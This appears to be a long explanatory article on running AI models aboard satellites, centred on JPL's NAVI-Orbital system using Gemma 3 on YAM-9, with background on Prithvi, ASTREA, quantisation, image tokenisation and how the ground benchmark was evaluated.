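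The team then retrained the heads on Kanyini images, again leaving the encoder unchanged. Accuracy on cloudy tiles rose to 97.2%, and the cloud and flood map scores rose to 90.1% and 91.5%. The model still performed strongly with only a quarter of the labelled images. But when the team used all the labels for flood mapping, a new head on the Prithvi encoder did worse than a network of the same design trained from scratch. This didn't happen when the team started from the Sentinel-2 head instead.

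The reference maps came from formulas that compare a pixel's brightness in two colour bands, and people then checked and corrected the results. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect how well the model learned those formulas. The flood head marks all surface water, so its map has to be compared with the usual shoreline to tell a flood from a lake, as EO-1's software did. The team had no reference data for landslides or biomass in Kanyini's images, so it could not test those two tasks there.

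Cloud detection therefore needed new training to do well on the new camera, while flood mapping needed it much less. JPL later used Gemma 3 on YAM-9 without such training.

### Two flight computers, no working camera

Du and colleagues ran the model on the ground rather than on Kanyini, because a fault in mid-2025 cut off contact with the satellite's camera and AI computer. They used an engineering model that was electrically equivalent to the equipment in orbit and had a Myriad 2, the same type of chip as the one on Φ-sat-1. Storing the weights in 16 bits, as that chip requires, shifted the scores by no more than 0.21 percentage points. NASA says the team uploaded Prithvi to Kanyini and tested it aboard two platforms in orbit, but this conflicts with the team's own account.

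The engineering model took 5.4 seconds to check a tile for cloud. A full Kanyini image, which has 88 tiles and covers about 25,000 square kilometres, took just over nine minutes at an average of 6.4 watts. Φ-sat-1's smaller network had needed about a third of a second for a tile with five times as many pixels, so Prithvi was more than 80 times slower per pixel on the same type of chip. A shared encoder makes more sense when the satellite runs several tasks on each image than when it only detects cloud. The cloud and flood maps took only slightly longer, at 5.5 and 5.7 seconds a tile, which suggests that the encoder accounts for most of the processing time. A satellite might be able to run the encoder once and pass the result to several heads, though the team timed each task separately.

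The test in orbit took place on IMAGIN-e, a payload that Thales Alenia Space and Microsoft built for the ISS. Its computer has 16 ordinary processor cores and no AI chip. At first, running the model heated the computer close to its temperature limit, and the computer shut itself down, which had not happened in the laboratory. After the team switched off some of the cores, all the remaining tests finished.

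Du and colleagues had planned to use new pictures from the payload's imager, but it had a power fault, so they sent up selected test images instead. The model searched these for clouds and floodwater, and its scores exactly matched those from the ground. This showed that the computer worked correctly in orbit, but not how the model would handle a new image taken in unfamiliar light or by a badly calibrated camera. Thales Alenia Space's *IMAGIN-e payload unlocks the potential of Space Edge Computing aboard the ISS* (2026) describes onboard models that immediately process images from the payload's sensors, but at the time of Du and colleagues' tests, one of those sensors had no power and the other was out of focus.

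Prithvi has no language component, so operators could not ask it what an image showed. Du told NASA that language models might in future let operators have a conversation with a satellite about its data.

### Language models answer questions without images of the Earth

By then, language models had run in orbit for other purposes. In August 2024 the consulting firm Booz Allen announced that it had run a language model on the ISS, and it believed this was the first in space. Two months later China Daily (2024) reported that the company ADA Space had tested a large AI model on a satellite 13 times between 25 September and 5 October. The model received several types of question while the satellite's temperature and operating conditions varied. ADA Space was mainly checking that the model and its computer would work in space.

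Booz Allen and Meta followed with Space Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that accepts both images and text, adapted to help astronauts with repairs (Booz Allen, 2025). An astronaut types a question, and the model answers from technical manuals and lists its sources. Reim reports in *Booz Allen, Meta Test 'Space Llama' AI System On Space Station* that a test on 24 April 2025 found the system "fully functional". Booz Allen also says that its adjustments eliminated all false responses and that built-in safeguards guarantee the model will never hallucinate, or make things up, but the company describes no test that could support such a guarantee. Although Space Llama was a VLM, it was meant to interpret images in manuals, and nobody was using it to observe the Earth.

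The start-up Starcloud launched Starcloud-1 in November 2025 with a much more powerful computer, which used an Nvidia H100, a chip designed for data centres on the ground. In December the satellite trained a small language model using nanoGPT, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. During training, such a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct continuation more likely. A CNBC headline on Starcloud's website calls this the first AI model trained in space, but Du and colleagues list two earlier satellites, ION-SCV 004 and SONATE-2, that could train models on board. Starcloud itself claims only that Starcloud-1 was the first spacecraft to train a large language model.

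Starcloud-1 also ran Gemma, from the same family of Google models that YAM-9 would use. Some versions of Gemma accept images, but there is no sign that Starcloud gave it any. Starcloud lists the Gemma run and the nanoGPT training as the satellite's achievements and mentions no work with images. The company intended to process radar images for the satellite operator Capella Space, but in May 2026 New Space Economy's *Orbital Data Centers Are Not Really an EO Business Even for Now* still described that work as planned. Starcloud's runs showed that a data-centre chip could train and run language models in orbit, but gave no evidence of how well Gemma could interpret a satellite picture.

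The Chinese company GuoXing Aerospace reported a similar test in January 2026, according to China Daily's *China's tech firm deploys AI model in orbit* (2026). It had uploaded Alibaba's language model Qwen3 to satellites already in orbit. Operators then transmitted questions, the model answered them on board, and the answers reached the ground within two minutes of the questions being sent. The company gave only the response time, not the quality of the answers, and did not mention any images.

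### ASTREA manages a computer's heat

A language model can also help run a spacecraft. In *ASTREA*, Mousist (2025) used one to help control the temperature of the IMAGIN-e computer on the ISS, the same computer on which Du's team had to switch off processor cores.

The main controller used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. It constantly adjusted the speed of 15 processor cores and switched them on or off. It earned rewards for keeping them busy without letting any sensor exceed a temperature limit. Its learning method maximises the total, over time, of:

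reward + α × H

H measures how varied the controller's choices are. A higher α makes the controller try more varied actions instead of repeating what has worked. A standard program normally adjusts α automatically, and Mousist used this as the baseline. In ASTREA, a compact version of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.54 billion parameters, set α instead.

At intervals, the software gave Qwen2.5 a short summary but no images. The summary covered how long the computer had typically run before passing the limit, how fast it had warmed, how often it had come within a degree of the limit, and the current α. The model gave a one-line reason and chose a command to raise, moderate, lower, keep or reset α. It ran on a single core and took from 40 seconds to more than eight minutes to answer. This was far too slow for direct control, so the reinforcement-learning controller kept running in the meantime.

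Each pair of figures in the table gives the baseline first and ASTREA second. An episode ends when a sensor exceeds the limit, so longer episodes mean better control.

| Test | Times over the limit | Average episode, in steps | Processor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, first 4 hours | 39 / 16 | 47 / 79 | 25.8% / 26.3% |
| Ground, 24 hours | 89 / 51 | 135 / 142 | 16.5% / 16.2% |
| ISS, advice based on 15 minutes of data | 66 / 82 | 450 / 364 | 40.2% / 22.9% |
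| ISS, advice based on 90 minutes of data | 66 / 22 | 450 / 1,555 | 40.2% / 48.3% |

On the ground, where temperatures changed slowly, the model's advice helped most in the first few hours. The first test in orbit, in September 2025, produced worse results than the baseline. The ISS circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is in sunlight for roughly half that time, so advice based on data from the last 15 minutes could arrive after the station had moved from sunlight into shadow. Mousist then gave the model data from a full orbit at a time. Since one orbit is much like the next, the advice was still useful when it arrived, and the computer exceeded its limit about a third as often as with the baseline.

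The results varied widely between runs. The baseline had 66 violations with a standard deviation of 24, and the first orbital test had 82 with a standard deviation of 33, so the apparent harm could be due to chance. The improvement in the second test was larger than this spread. However, Mousist compared both tests with the same baseline figures, and the sunlight reaching the ISS changes over the weeks, so some of the improvement may come from when each test ran. The prompt also contained explicit rules, such as lowering α when the computer had been running long and close to its limit. A few lines of ordinary code could apply such rules without a language model, but Mousist did not test this.

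### Combining images and language

A Chinese satellite came closer to joining the two abilities. *The Intelligent Machine Center has developed a space-based large-scale model* (Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025) describes JigonGPT, which combines a language model with an image encoder. The developers cut it from 1.02 billion parameters to 0.23 billion, which reportedly reduced its performance at interpreting satellite images by 5.2%. They measured this partly with BLEU-4, which counts the runs of up to four words that a model's text shares with a reference text, so a description can score well and still get an important detail wrong.

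Engineers uploaded the model to an Earth observation satellite, Dongfang Huiyan Gaofen 01, in 12 sessions, and it had been in orbit for more than 100 days by 10 May 2025. The institute lists image analysis and dialogue among the model's functions and says that a character based on it posts on Chinese social media. However, the institute gives no example of the model answering a question in orbit about an image from the satellite's camera, and its performance figures do not come from such a test.

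Other satellites were using larger models to find particular objects. EHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026) describes the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a group of 12 satellites launched in May 2025. In November, one of its models, with eight billion parameters, searched 189 square kilometres of north-west China and identified stadiums and bridges despite heavy snow. The article does not give an error rate or identify the camera that supplied the images. The Chinese University of Hong Kong launched another satellite with a large AI model on 12 February 2026, but a month later CUHK (2026) described only its planned uses.

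On 25 March 2026, Planet's satellite Pelican-4 photographed the airport at Alice Springs in Australia, and its onboard computer detected the aeroplanes in the image (Via Satellite, 2026). The computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, from the same range as YAM-9's. The reported output was still a set of detected aeroplanes, and none of these teams had yet reported a model in orbit that answered open questions about images from its own satellite's camera.

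## How the April 2026 system works: satellite, model and software

NAVI-Orbital passed images straight from YAM-9 to Gemma 3 and let operators on the ground ask questions about them. JPL used the model without retraining it and built the software around it. That software supplied the images and instructions, kept the steps in order and handled the answers.

### YAM-9 and its computer

Loft Orbital operates satellites for customers who want to put an instrument or a program in orbit without building a spacecraft. YAM stands for "Yet Another Mission". Loft Orbital's *YAM-9* (2025) reports that the satellite reached orbit on 28 November 2025 on SpaceX's Transporter-15 flight and that the company soon made contact with it.

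The satellite carries equipment for several customers, including Dragonette-005, a hyperspectral camera from the company Wyvern. Like EO-1's Hyperion, it records many narrow bands of light. The preprint's abstract refers only to "uncorrected YAM-9 imagery" and doesn't name the camera. Gemma 3 works with ordinary colour pictures, which have a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so software would have to reduce a hyperspectral image to three bands before the model could use it. The model would get no information from the other bands. "Uncorrected" means that the model received the images without the clean-up that computers on the ground normally do first.

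YAM-9 was a good place to try this because Loft Orbital had built it partly to test AI hardware. Loft Orbital's *Loft’s YAM-9 to Demonstrate New AI Compute Architecture in Space* (2025) describes plans for "multi-node" computing on board, in which several processors share the work. According to Fernholz, the satellite is a pathfinder for the company's AI projects in orbit.

Its Jetson AGX Orin is a compact computer that Nvidia designed for machines such as robots. Nvidia sells it with 32 or 64 gigabytes of memory, two to four times as much as the Orin NX on which Li and colleagues tested their models. The main processor shares this memory with the GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic for an AI model, so the model's weights, the images and all the computer's programs must fit in it together. NAVI-Orbital ran Gemma 3 on the GPU.

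Users can set the computer's power limit between about 15 and 60 watts. At 60 watts, an answer that takes 20 seconds uses a third of a watt-hour. Running at that level for a whole 95-minute orbit would use 95 watt-hours, so it makes sense to run the model only when there is an image to analyse.

### An assistant for astronauts

The project began when Juan Delfa Victoria, a technical leader in JPL's AI group, and his colleague Taran Cyriac John were thinking about digital assistants for astronauts on the Moon or Mars. Delfa Victoria told Fernholz that people in pressurised suits can't tap on a keyboard, so they would need an assistant they could talk to, like those in films and video games. This idea, which Fernholz calls NAVI-Space, led to the satellite software.

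An astronaut on Mars could not rely on a model in a data centre on Earth, because a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel each way. The model would have to run on a computer nearby. A satellite in low Earth orbit is much closer, but it is out of contact with the ground for most of each orbit, so it also needs a model on board to respond to an image straight away.

Fernholz reports that the engineers had to reduce how many libraries and how much memory the software around Gemma 3 needed. A library is ready-made code that other programs can use. AI software often uses dozens of libraries, and each may depend on others, including code for training models or for hardware that the satellite doesn't have. The extra code does little harm on a desktop computer, but on a satellite it lengthens uploads, uses memory that the model needs, and gives engineers more to test.

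### Fitting the model into memory

The preprint's abstract and ScienceAlert identify the model only as Gemma 3, without its size or numerical precision. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters share an image encoder, so YAM-9 presumably carried one of these three. ScienceAlert calls the Gemma 3 models small enough to run on laptops, which fits the 4-billion-parameter version best.

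Precision is the number of bits the computer uses to store each weight. At 16 bits, or two bytes, 4 billion weights take up 8 gigabytes. At 4 bits, or half a byte, they take up 2 gigabytes. Engineers call this reduction in precision quantisation.

A 4-bit number can have only 16 values. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the software can divide this range into steps of 0.1 and store each weight as the nearest step, so that 0.234 becomes 0.2. A group with a smaller range can use finer steps, so the software also has to store the scale for each group. If 32 weights share one 16-bit scale, each weight effectively takes up 4.5 bits, and the model needs 2.25 gigabytes instead of 2. Each rounding error is small, but a model multiplies and adds billions of these numbers, so engineers have to test how much the errors change its answers.

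Quantisation also makes the model faster, because the computer has to read nearly all the weights from memory to write each token. The Jetson AGX Orin can read about 205 gigabytes a second. Dividing this figure by the size of the weights in gigabytes gives each version's maximum speed in tokens per second, though a real program would be slower.

| Version of Gemma 3 | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Top speed at 16 bits | Top speed at 4 bits |
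|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB | 26 tokens a second | 102 tokens a second |
| 12 billion parameters | 24 GB | 12 GB | 6 GB | 9 tokens a second | 34 tokens a second |
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 4 tokens a second | 15 tokens a second |

All three versions would fit in 32 gigabytes at 4 bits. With 64 gigabytes, even the largest would fit at 16 bits, leaving only 10 gigabytes for everything else. Speed is a stronger reason than memory to choose a small model. At 16 bits, a description of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, would take at least 4 seconds with the smallest version and 26 seconds with the largest. The computer draws power and gives off heat throughout.

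### From pixels to words

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) between them describe how the model handles an image:

1. The software resizes the image to a square of 896 by 896 pixels.
2. It cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which form a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches.
3. The image encoder, a network with about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a list of numbers. Like Prithvi's encoder, it then adjusts each list according to the contents of the other patches.
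4. The model averages the lists in each block of four by four patches. This leaves a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 visual tokens.
5. It multiplies each visual token by a table of learned weights, which gives it the same length as the lists that stand for words.
6. It inserts the visual tokens into the prompt, and the language model processes the words and the image together. In the 4-billion version, the language model has 34 layers.

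The averaging in the fourth step greatly reduces computation because the language model compares tokens with each other, and 4,096 tokens make about 16.8 million possible pairings, while 256 make about 65,500. However, averaging also loses fine detail. If a boat occupies one patch and the other 15 patches in its block show open sea, the boat's patch contributes only a sixteenth of the average. This doesn't necessarily erase the boat, because the encoder has already let neighbouring patches influence each other, but it makes small objects easier to miss.

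All three versions of the model receive the same 256 tokens because they share the same encoder, which Google kept unchanged while training them. A larger version may interpret the tokens better, but it gets no more detail from the image.

Gemma 3 can connect images with words because of how its encoder, a version of a network called SigLIP, first learned. Prithvi's encoder learned from satellite images alone, but SigLIP learned from pictures paired with text. During training, it turns a picture into one list of numbers, *x*, while a second network turns a piece of text into another, *y*. The software then calculates a score for how well they match:

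s = t × (x · y) + b

Here x · y means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The software also learns the values *t* and *b*. If the text belongs to the picture, the penalty is log(1 + e^(−s)). If it belongs to a different picture, the penalty is log(1 + e^s). A score of 2 therefore gives a penalty of 0.13 for a true pair and 2.13 for a false one. Over very many pairs, this moves a picture of a harbour towards texts about harbours and away from texts about forests. Google then trained the encoder further on the kinds of tasks a visual assistant has to do.

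The encoder's ability to recognize something depends on what appeared in its training data, so nobody has to choose the categories in advance, as engineers did for EO-1 and Φ-sat-1. A common sight such as a bridge probably appears in that data many times, while a rare type of industrial plant seen from above may hardly appear at all.

The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

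P(k) = e^(z_k) ÷ Σ e^(z_j)

Suppose the answer so far is "Water covers the", and the only plausible next words are "quay", with a score of 3, "road", with 2, and "field", with 0. Their rounded probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4%. The software can always choose the most likely word, or it can sometimes choose another at random. With random choices, the same image and prompt may produce different descriptions. The software adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

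### Small objects disappear when the image shrinks

A satellite image is often much larger than 896 pixels across, so the first step, resizing it to 896 by 896, discards most of its pixels. For a hypothetical frame of 4,096 by 3,072 pixels, resizing divides the width by 4.6 and the height by 3.4, so an object 20 pixels wide shrinks to 4.4 pixels. Because the frame isn't square, resizing also turns a round fuel tank into an oval unless the software crops or pads the frame first.

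If each original pixel covers 5 m, as with CogniSAT-6's camera, the 20-pixel object could be a ship 100 m long and 15 m wide. After resizing, it is about four pixels long and one pixel wide. Each visual token covers 1.28 by 0.96 km, so the ship fills a tiny part of one token's area. A 3 km runway would still be 131 pixels long. The model is therefore better suited to describing a whole scene, such as an airport beside a town, than to counting small boats.

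The team's requests in April were closer to the first kind. Fernholz reports that the researchers asked the model to classify images where nature meets human development, and to identify infrastructure around railway hubs. A railway yard can be several kilometres long, and its parallel tracks make a distinctive pattern even when each track is too thin to see.

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* states that small objects can disappear and text can become unreadable. Its remedy, Pan & Scan, cuts a large image into equal, non-overlapping pieces and resizes each to 896 by 896 pixels. The hypothetical frame divides into 12 squares, each 1,024 pixels on a side. The 20-pixel ship would then be 17.5 pixels long, four times as long as when the whole frame is resized at once.

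Pan & Scan slows processing on the satellite because the encoder has to run 12 times and the language model has to process 3,072 visual tokens instead of 256. A ship that lies across a boundary is also split in two, and the model has to recognise both parts as one ship. Users can turn Pan & Scan off when speed matters more, or limit the number of pieces each image is divided into. The delay would be worthwhile for an operator looking for ships, but not for one who only wants to know whether an image shows a town or a forest.

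### Following an image through the software

A VLM needs other software to give it the right image at the right time, check that it has finished and put its answer where the radio can send it. NAVI-Orbital, which Fernholz describes as a harness for Gemma 3, divides this work among three agents, self-contained parts of the program that pass tasks to each other. According to the preprint, which ScienceAlert quotes, the orchestrator coordinates the process, the detector analyses, classifies and summarises images, and the dialog agent lets operators ask about the results.

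The agents work within a state machine, a program that moves between a limited number of defined steps according to set rules. JPL built it with LangGraph, an open-source library for organising AI programs. The developer defines a graph in which each node is a step and each connecting line is a permitted route to another step. The steps share a record called the state. Each step reads from this record and adds its results, and the record's contents can determine which step comes next.

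The arrangement limits how much the language model decides. Gemma 3's wording may vary from one image to the next, but the program still follows routes that engineers defined. Engineers can also test each step separately and replace one without rewriting the others. According to the preprint, this makes NAVI adaptable to other missions "without rebuilding from scratch".

The detector outputs a category for the scene and a description of what the scene contains and how its features relate to each other. Earlier satellites did not provide such descriptions. CogniSAT-6, for example, could list the ships in a port but could not report that a railway line ended at the quay beside them.

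The flooded river port shows how the parts could work together. The prompt and answers here are invented:

1. An operator writes a prompt that asks the model to classify the scene as a port, town, farmland or open water, to describe it in two sentences, and to report whether water covers the quay. A ground station sends the prompt to the satellite.
2. The satellite photographs the port. The orchestrator starts a record with the image's location in storage, the time and the prompt, and calls the detector.
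3. The detector prepares the image and passes it to Gemma 3 with the prompt. The model returns the category "port" and a description: "A river port with two quays and a row of warehouses. Brown water covers the lower quay and part of the road behind it."
4. The detector adds this to the record. A rule then checks that the category is one of the four in the prompt. If the model has answered "harbour" instead, the rule can send the image back to the detector for another try, or mark the result as failed.
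5. The satellite transmits the category and the description on its next pass.
6. The operator asks whether any road to the warehouses is still dry. The orchestrator passes the question to the dialog agent, which gives it to Gemma 3 along with the record, and the satellite sends down the reply.

Asking for a category from a short list makes the answers easier for other software to use, because a program can sort thousands of records marked "port" or "farmland" more easily than thousands of differently worded sentences. The list also makes accuracy easier to measure. In the team's ground tests, the system classified 88% of images correctly. But the list brings back the main weakness of a fixed-category classifier, which an operator can reduce by adding "none of these" to the prompt.

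The dialog agent can answer a follow-up question only if it has enough information. If it has only the description, it can't answer a question about a road that the description leaves out. If the satellite still has the image, the model can process it again with the new question. Both cases depend on the radio link. An operator might exchange several questions and answers with the satellite during a five-minute contact, but a question that arrives too late has to wait for another pass.

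The detector and the dialog agent both use Gemma 3, so the computer needs only one copy of the weights in memory, much as Prithvi's heads shared one encoder.

### A new prompt instead of new software

According to the preprint, making a satellite recognise a new feature has in the past required engineers to write command sequences (timed lists of instructions in the spacecraft's own format), retest the onboard software and upload new binaries, the files that the computer runs. With NAVI-Orbital, the team writes, changing the target "amounts to editing and uploading a new prompt". The team adds that this opens the work to people with no training in writing command sequences. A flood specialist, for example, could describe in her own words what to look for.

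A new prompt is a much smaller upload than new model weights. If a ground station can send data to a satellite at 1 megabit a second, a 500-byte prompt takes 4 milliseconds. New weights for a 4-billion-parameter model, stored at 4 bits each, would take about 4.4 hours, or 53 five-minute contacts.

Engineers have also been making conventional updates smaller. *SateLight* (2025) presents an update system for satellites that run their programs in containers, which package each program with the libraries it needs. The system is meant to update software written in many different languages on satellites that have little processing power, memory or energy to spare for complicated installations.

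Software on the ground compares the old container with the new one and finds the lines or chunks that changed. The ground station sends only these, and the satellite applies them to the copy it already has to build the new version. If the update fails, the satellite returns to the last version that worked, so nobody has to upload the whole program again.

The developers tested the system on BUPT-2, a working satellite in low Earth orbit. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) reports that the system cut transmission time by an average of 56.5% compared with the best existing method, and by up to 91%. Rebuilding the program on board added about two seconds, and every update was correct. However, the system assumes that a program doesn't need to keep data between runs, and it updates one satellite at a time.

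The savings depend on how much of the old program the satellite can reuse. Fixing a mistake may change only a few lines, but retraining a whole neural network changes almost all of its weights, leaving much less to reuse. A prompt has its greatest advantage here, because it gives the model a new task without changing the weights.

Prompts can't fully replace software updates. A new prompt can't repair a fault in the orchestrator, make the camera sharper, or give Gemma 3 knowledge it didn't acquire in training. If the model can't tell a flooded field from a rice paddy, an operator can describe the difference in the prompt, but engineers may eventually have to retrain the model. *AI Infrastructure in Space* calls an onboard model "a one-shot demo" if it has no reliable way to deliver, update and undo changes.

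A plain-English instruction still needs testing. A bad prompt is less likely than a bad binary to crash the computer, but it can easily produce wrong answers. Wording can matter too. "Find flooding" and "Is any normally dry land under water?" might give different results for the same image. To answer the second, the model must also work out where the land is normally dry, which a single image may not show. An operator would be wise to try a prompt on stored images first, using a ground computer running the same model. This could take hours instead of the weeks or months that EO-1's team needed for a new version of its software. JPL did not test how NAVI-Orbital responds to prompts written to mislead it.

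### Sending 500 bytes instead of 37.7 megabytes

Once the satellite has described an image, it can send the description to the ground and leave the image in storage. The preprint calls this semantic compression. The receiver gets only a statement of what the picture shows, whereas ordinary compression, such as JPEG, lets the receiver rebuild the picture exactly or approximately.

The hypothetical frame of 4,096 by 3,072 pixels takes up 37.7 megabytes, with one byte per pixel for each of red, green and blue, while a description of 500 characters, or about 80 words, takes up 500 bytes.

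37,700,000 ÷ 500 = 75,400

The description is therefore about 75,000 times smaller than the frame. At 100 megabits a second, the satellite would need three seconds to send the frame and 0.00004 seconds to send the description. Operators normally compress images before sending them, so the difference in practice would be smaller. Compressed at four to one, the frame would be 9.4 megabytes, still about 19,000 times the size of the description.

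The ratio matters less than it appears to, because the computer soon replaces the radio as the bottleneck. A five-minute contact at 100 megabits a second is enough to send 99 uncompressed frames, or nearly 400 compressed four to one. On the satellites that Huang and colleagues used, a small VLM took about 22 seconds per frame. At that rate, describing 99 frames would take 36 minutes, and 400 would take almost two and a half hours, longer than an orbit. YAM-9's computer may well be faster, but the satellite would still have to supply power and get rid of heat while the computer ran.

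Semantic compression therefore helps most when the radio link is slow or the answer is urgent. A satellite far from any ground station can send 500 bytes through a relay satellite, as CogniSAT-6 did with its ship reports, even if the relay cannot carry a full image. An emergency office could then learn about the flooding at the port before the pictures arrive.

The same idea works for data other than images. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* describes how the company Satlyt uses a Gemma model to deal with faults on a spacecraft. The model writes a short diagnosis with a recommendation, so the spacecraft doesn't have to send down large volumes of technical data for people to search. Engineers still need the original data to check a diagnosis that looks doubtful.

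An 80-word description leaves out most of the detail in an image, and many different images would fit it. "Brown water covers the lower quay" doesn't give the outline of the flood, so nobody can calculate its area or lay it over a street map. It also doesn't give the water's exact colour, which a specialist might use to estimate how much mud it carries. CogniSAT-6's software was much less flexible, but it reported the position, size and direction of each ship. Researchers also can't compare a description pixel by pixel with a newer image, or use it years later to answer a question nobody thought of at the time, such as whether the warehouses had solar panels.

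A satellite can avoid some of these losses by sending the descriptions first and storing the images for as long as it has room. People on the ground read the descriptions and request the images they want. If they request 10 images out of every 1,000, the satellite sends 0.5 megabytes of descriptions and 377 megabytes of images, instead of 37,700 megabytes. That reduces the total by a factor of about 100, far less than the factor of 75,000 from sending only descriptions, but it would still relieve a crowded link. However, the model could miss a flood and describe an ordinary port. Nobody would then have a reason to request that image, and the satellite would eventually delete it to make room for others.

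Operators could guard against this by having the satellite send a small copy of each image along with its description. The 896-by-896-pixel version that Gemma 3 receives is about 0.6 megabytes after four-to-one compression, and a 100-megabit link can send it in a twentieth of a second. Sending the copy would reduce the saving to about 63 to 1, but a person on the ground could then compare the description with the picture the model processed.

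## What the system did on the ground and in orbit

JPL tested NAVI-Orbital first on 7,960 labelled aerial images from a public collection, then on a flatsat (a satellite's electronics laid out on a bench), and finally on YAM-9 itself. By 1 July 2026 the system had handled two live captures in orbit, so nearly all the evidence about its accuracy comes from images that YAM-9 did not take.

### The ground benchmark

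The labelled images came from AID, the Aerial Image Dataset, which Gui-Song Xia and colleagues published in 2017. They collected 10,000 pictures from Google Earth, each 600 by 600 pixels, and sorted them into 30 categories of 220 to 420 pictures each. The categories include landscapes such as desert and forest, single structures such as bridges and stadiums, and land uses such as schools and resorts. A pixel covers 0.5 to 8 m of ground, so one picture may show a single stadium and another a stretch of mountains almost 5 km across.

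Xia's team deliberately included categories that look alike. A playground and a stadium can both contain a running track, and the main difference is whether stands surround it. Desert and bare land have similar colours and textures. The three residential categories are dense, medium and sparse, and people could reasonably disagree about which one an area belongs in.

JPL used what *NAVI-Orbital* calls a curated version of the collection, which left out 2,040 of the 10,000 images. The choice of categories can change the score considerably. ScienceAlert's *In a first for science this AI satellite can identify what it sees from space* lists residential areas, beaches, agricultural zones and mountains as four of the categories. AID divides residential areas into three categories by density, so JPL may have merged them, or ScienceAlert may have simplified the names.

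Merging the three residential categories into one would make the test easier. AID has 1,000 residential images. If a model always recognised housing but judged its density correctly only 70% of the time, it would get 300 of these images wrong with three categories and none wrong with one. In a test of 7,960 images, that alone would raise the score by almost four percentage points. The merged category might also be more useful to a flood team that only wants to know whether people live in an area.

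The system classified 88.16% of the images correctly, which means that it got about 7,018 right and 942 wrong. The standard formula for the sampling error, at 95% confidence, gives:

1.96 × √(0.8816 × 0.1184 ÷ 7,960) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

If JPL repeated the test with new images of the same kind and in the same proportions, the score would therefore probably fall between 87.4% and 88.9%. The second decimal place in 88.16% means little. No whole number of correct answers out of 7,960 rounds to 88.16%, since 7,017 gives 88.15% and 7,018 gives 88.17%. The team may have cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, or averaged the scores for each category.

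Random guessing among AID's 30 categories would be right about 3% of the time. In 2017, the best method from Xia's team got about 90% right after training on half of the collection. Gemma 3 came close to that figure without any training by JPL on the collection, although the two results aren't exactly comparable because JPL used fewer images and perhaps fewer categories. AID has been public since 2017, so the very large body of images Google used to train Gemma 3 may have included some AID pictures or the Google Earth views behind them.

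The overall score also doesn't show which mistakes the model made. Its 942 errors could include every picture in two categories of 400 pictures each, if it did very well on the rest. It most likely confused similar pairs, such as desert and bare land. Image classifiers tend to do better on natural scenes like beaches and forests than on schools or resorts, which people define by use as much as by appearance. An operator could therefore probably expect accuracy above 88% for beaches and below 88% for schools.

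The score also covers only part of what NAVI-Orbital produces. AID has one label per picture, which is enough to check whether the model correctly chose "port", but not to check a statement that the port has two quays with a railway beside them. AID also has no questions for the dialog agent. Grading descriptions takes much more work, because someone has to check each statement against the picture.

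*OmniEarth* (2026), a benchmark of 9,295 Earth observation images with 44,210 questions and instructions checked by hand, gives an idea of what such a test involves. Its 28 tasks include counting objects, locating them, outlining them and comparing images from different times. Its developers tested 19 VLMs and found them still weak in fine-grained understanding, reasoning and robustness. A model may therefore score well at sorting images into broad categories but poorly at counting the ships in them.

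### From Google Earth to a satellite's own camera

Even for classification alone, 88% isn't a valid estimate of YAM-9's performance. The sampling error of 0.7 points covers only the random choice of AID images for the test. It doesn't account for a change of camera, and adding more Google Earth pictures wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

One difference is that Xia's team picked good examples of each category, so a picture labelled "bridge" has a bridge in it, usually near the middle. A satellite photographs whatever is beneath it, including open sea and a lot of cloud. AID has no category for cloud, so a model that must pick one of AID's labels will mislabel a solid white frame.

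The mix of scenes matters too. Suppose a model gets 97% of easy scenes right and 75% of hard ones. On a benchmark with 60% easy scenes, its score is:

0.6 × 97 + 0.4 × 75 = 88.2%

If a customer uses the satellite mainly to photograph cities and industrial areas, and only 20% of the scenes are easy, the same model with the same camera scores 79.4%. Over an empty desert, it would score higher than on the benchmark.

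Image size is another mismatch. An AID picture is smaller than the square that Gemma 3 works on, so it loses no detail in resizing, but the hypothetical frame of 4,096 by 3,072 pixels would. At 5 m per pixel, that frame covers about 315 square kilometres, as much ground as about 870 AID pictures at 1 m per pixel. An area that large can easily contain a town, a river, farmland and an airport, so no single AID category would be correct for all of it. Cutting the frame into pieces with Pan & Scan would bring the task closer to the benchmark.

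*OmniEarth* lists differences in scale and sensor type among the challenges that benchmarks of everyday photographs miss. AID avoids part of this problem because its pictures show the Earth from above and come from several cameras. But they were collected from Google Earth, which displays pictures with the colours already balanced and the ground fitted to a map, whereas YAM-9 gave Gemma 3 uncorrected pictures.

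### Rehearsing on the flatsat

After testing whether the model could recognise a scene, JPL tested whether the whole system would run on a satellite, in a second stage called Flatsat validation in the preprint. A flatsat normally has the same computer and connections as the spacecraft, spread out on a table where engineers can reach them. They can load the software the same way it will be loaded in orbit, feed in stored images as if they had come from the camera, and follow each answer to the place where the radio would collect it.

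Tests on a flatsat can reveal problems that never appear on a desktop computer, such as a brief peak in memory use while the model processes an image. Engineers can also interrupt the power halfway through an answer, supply a damaged image file, or send a prompt that is too long to see whether the software recovers. The worst result is usually a restart, whereas in orbit engineers may have to wait for the next pass to find out what happened.

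Bench tests can also show whether the benchmark score applies to the flight software. It does only if the satellite's copy of the model has the same weights, at the same precision, and receives the same kind of prompt. A simple check is to run a few hundred AID pictures on the flatsat and compare the answers with those from the original test. If the two versions chose the same category for each of 300 randomly selected pictures, they would disagree on fewer than about 1% of such pictures, at 95% confidence.

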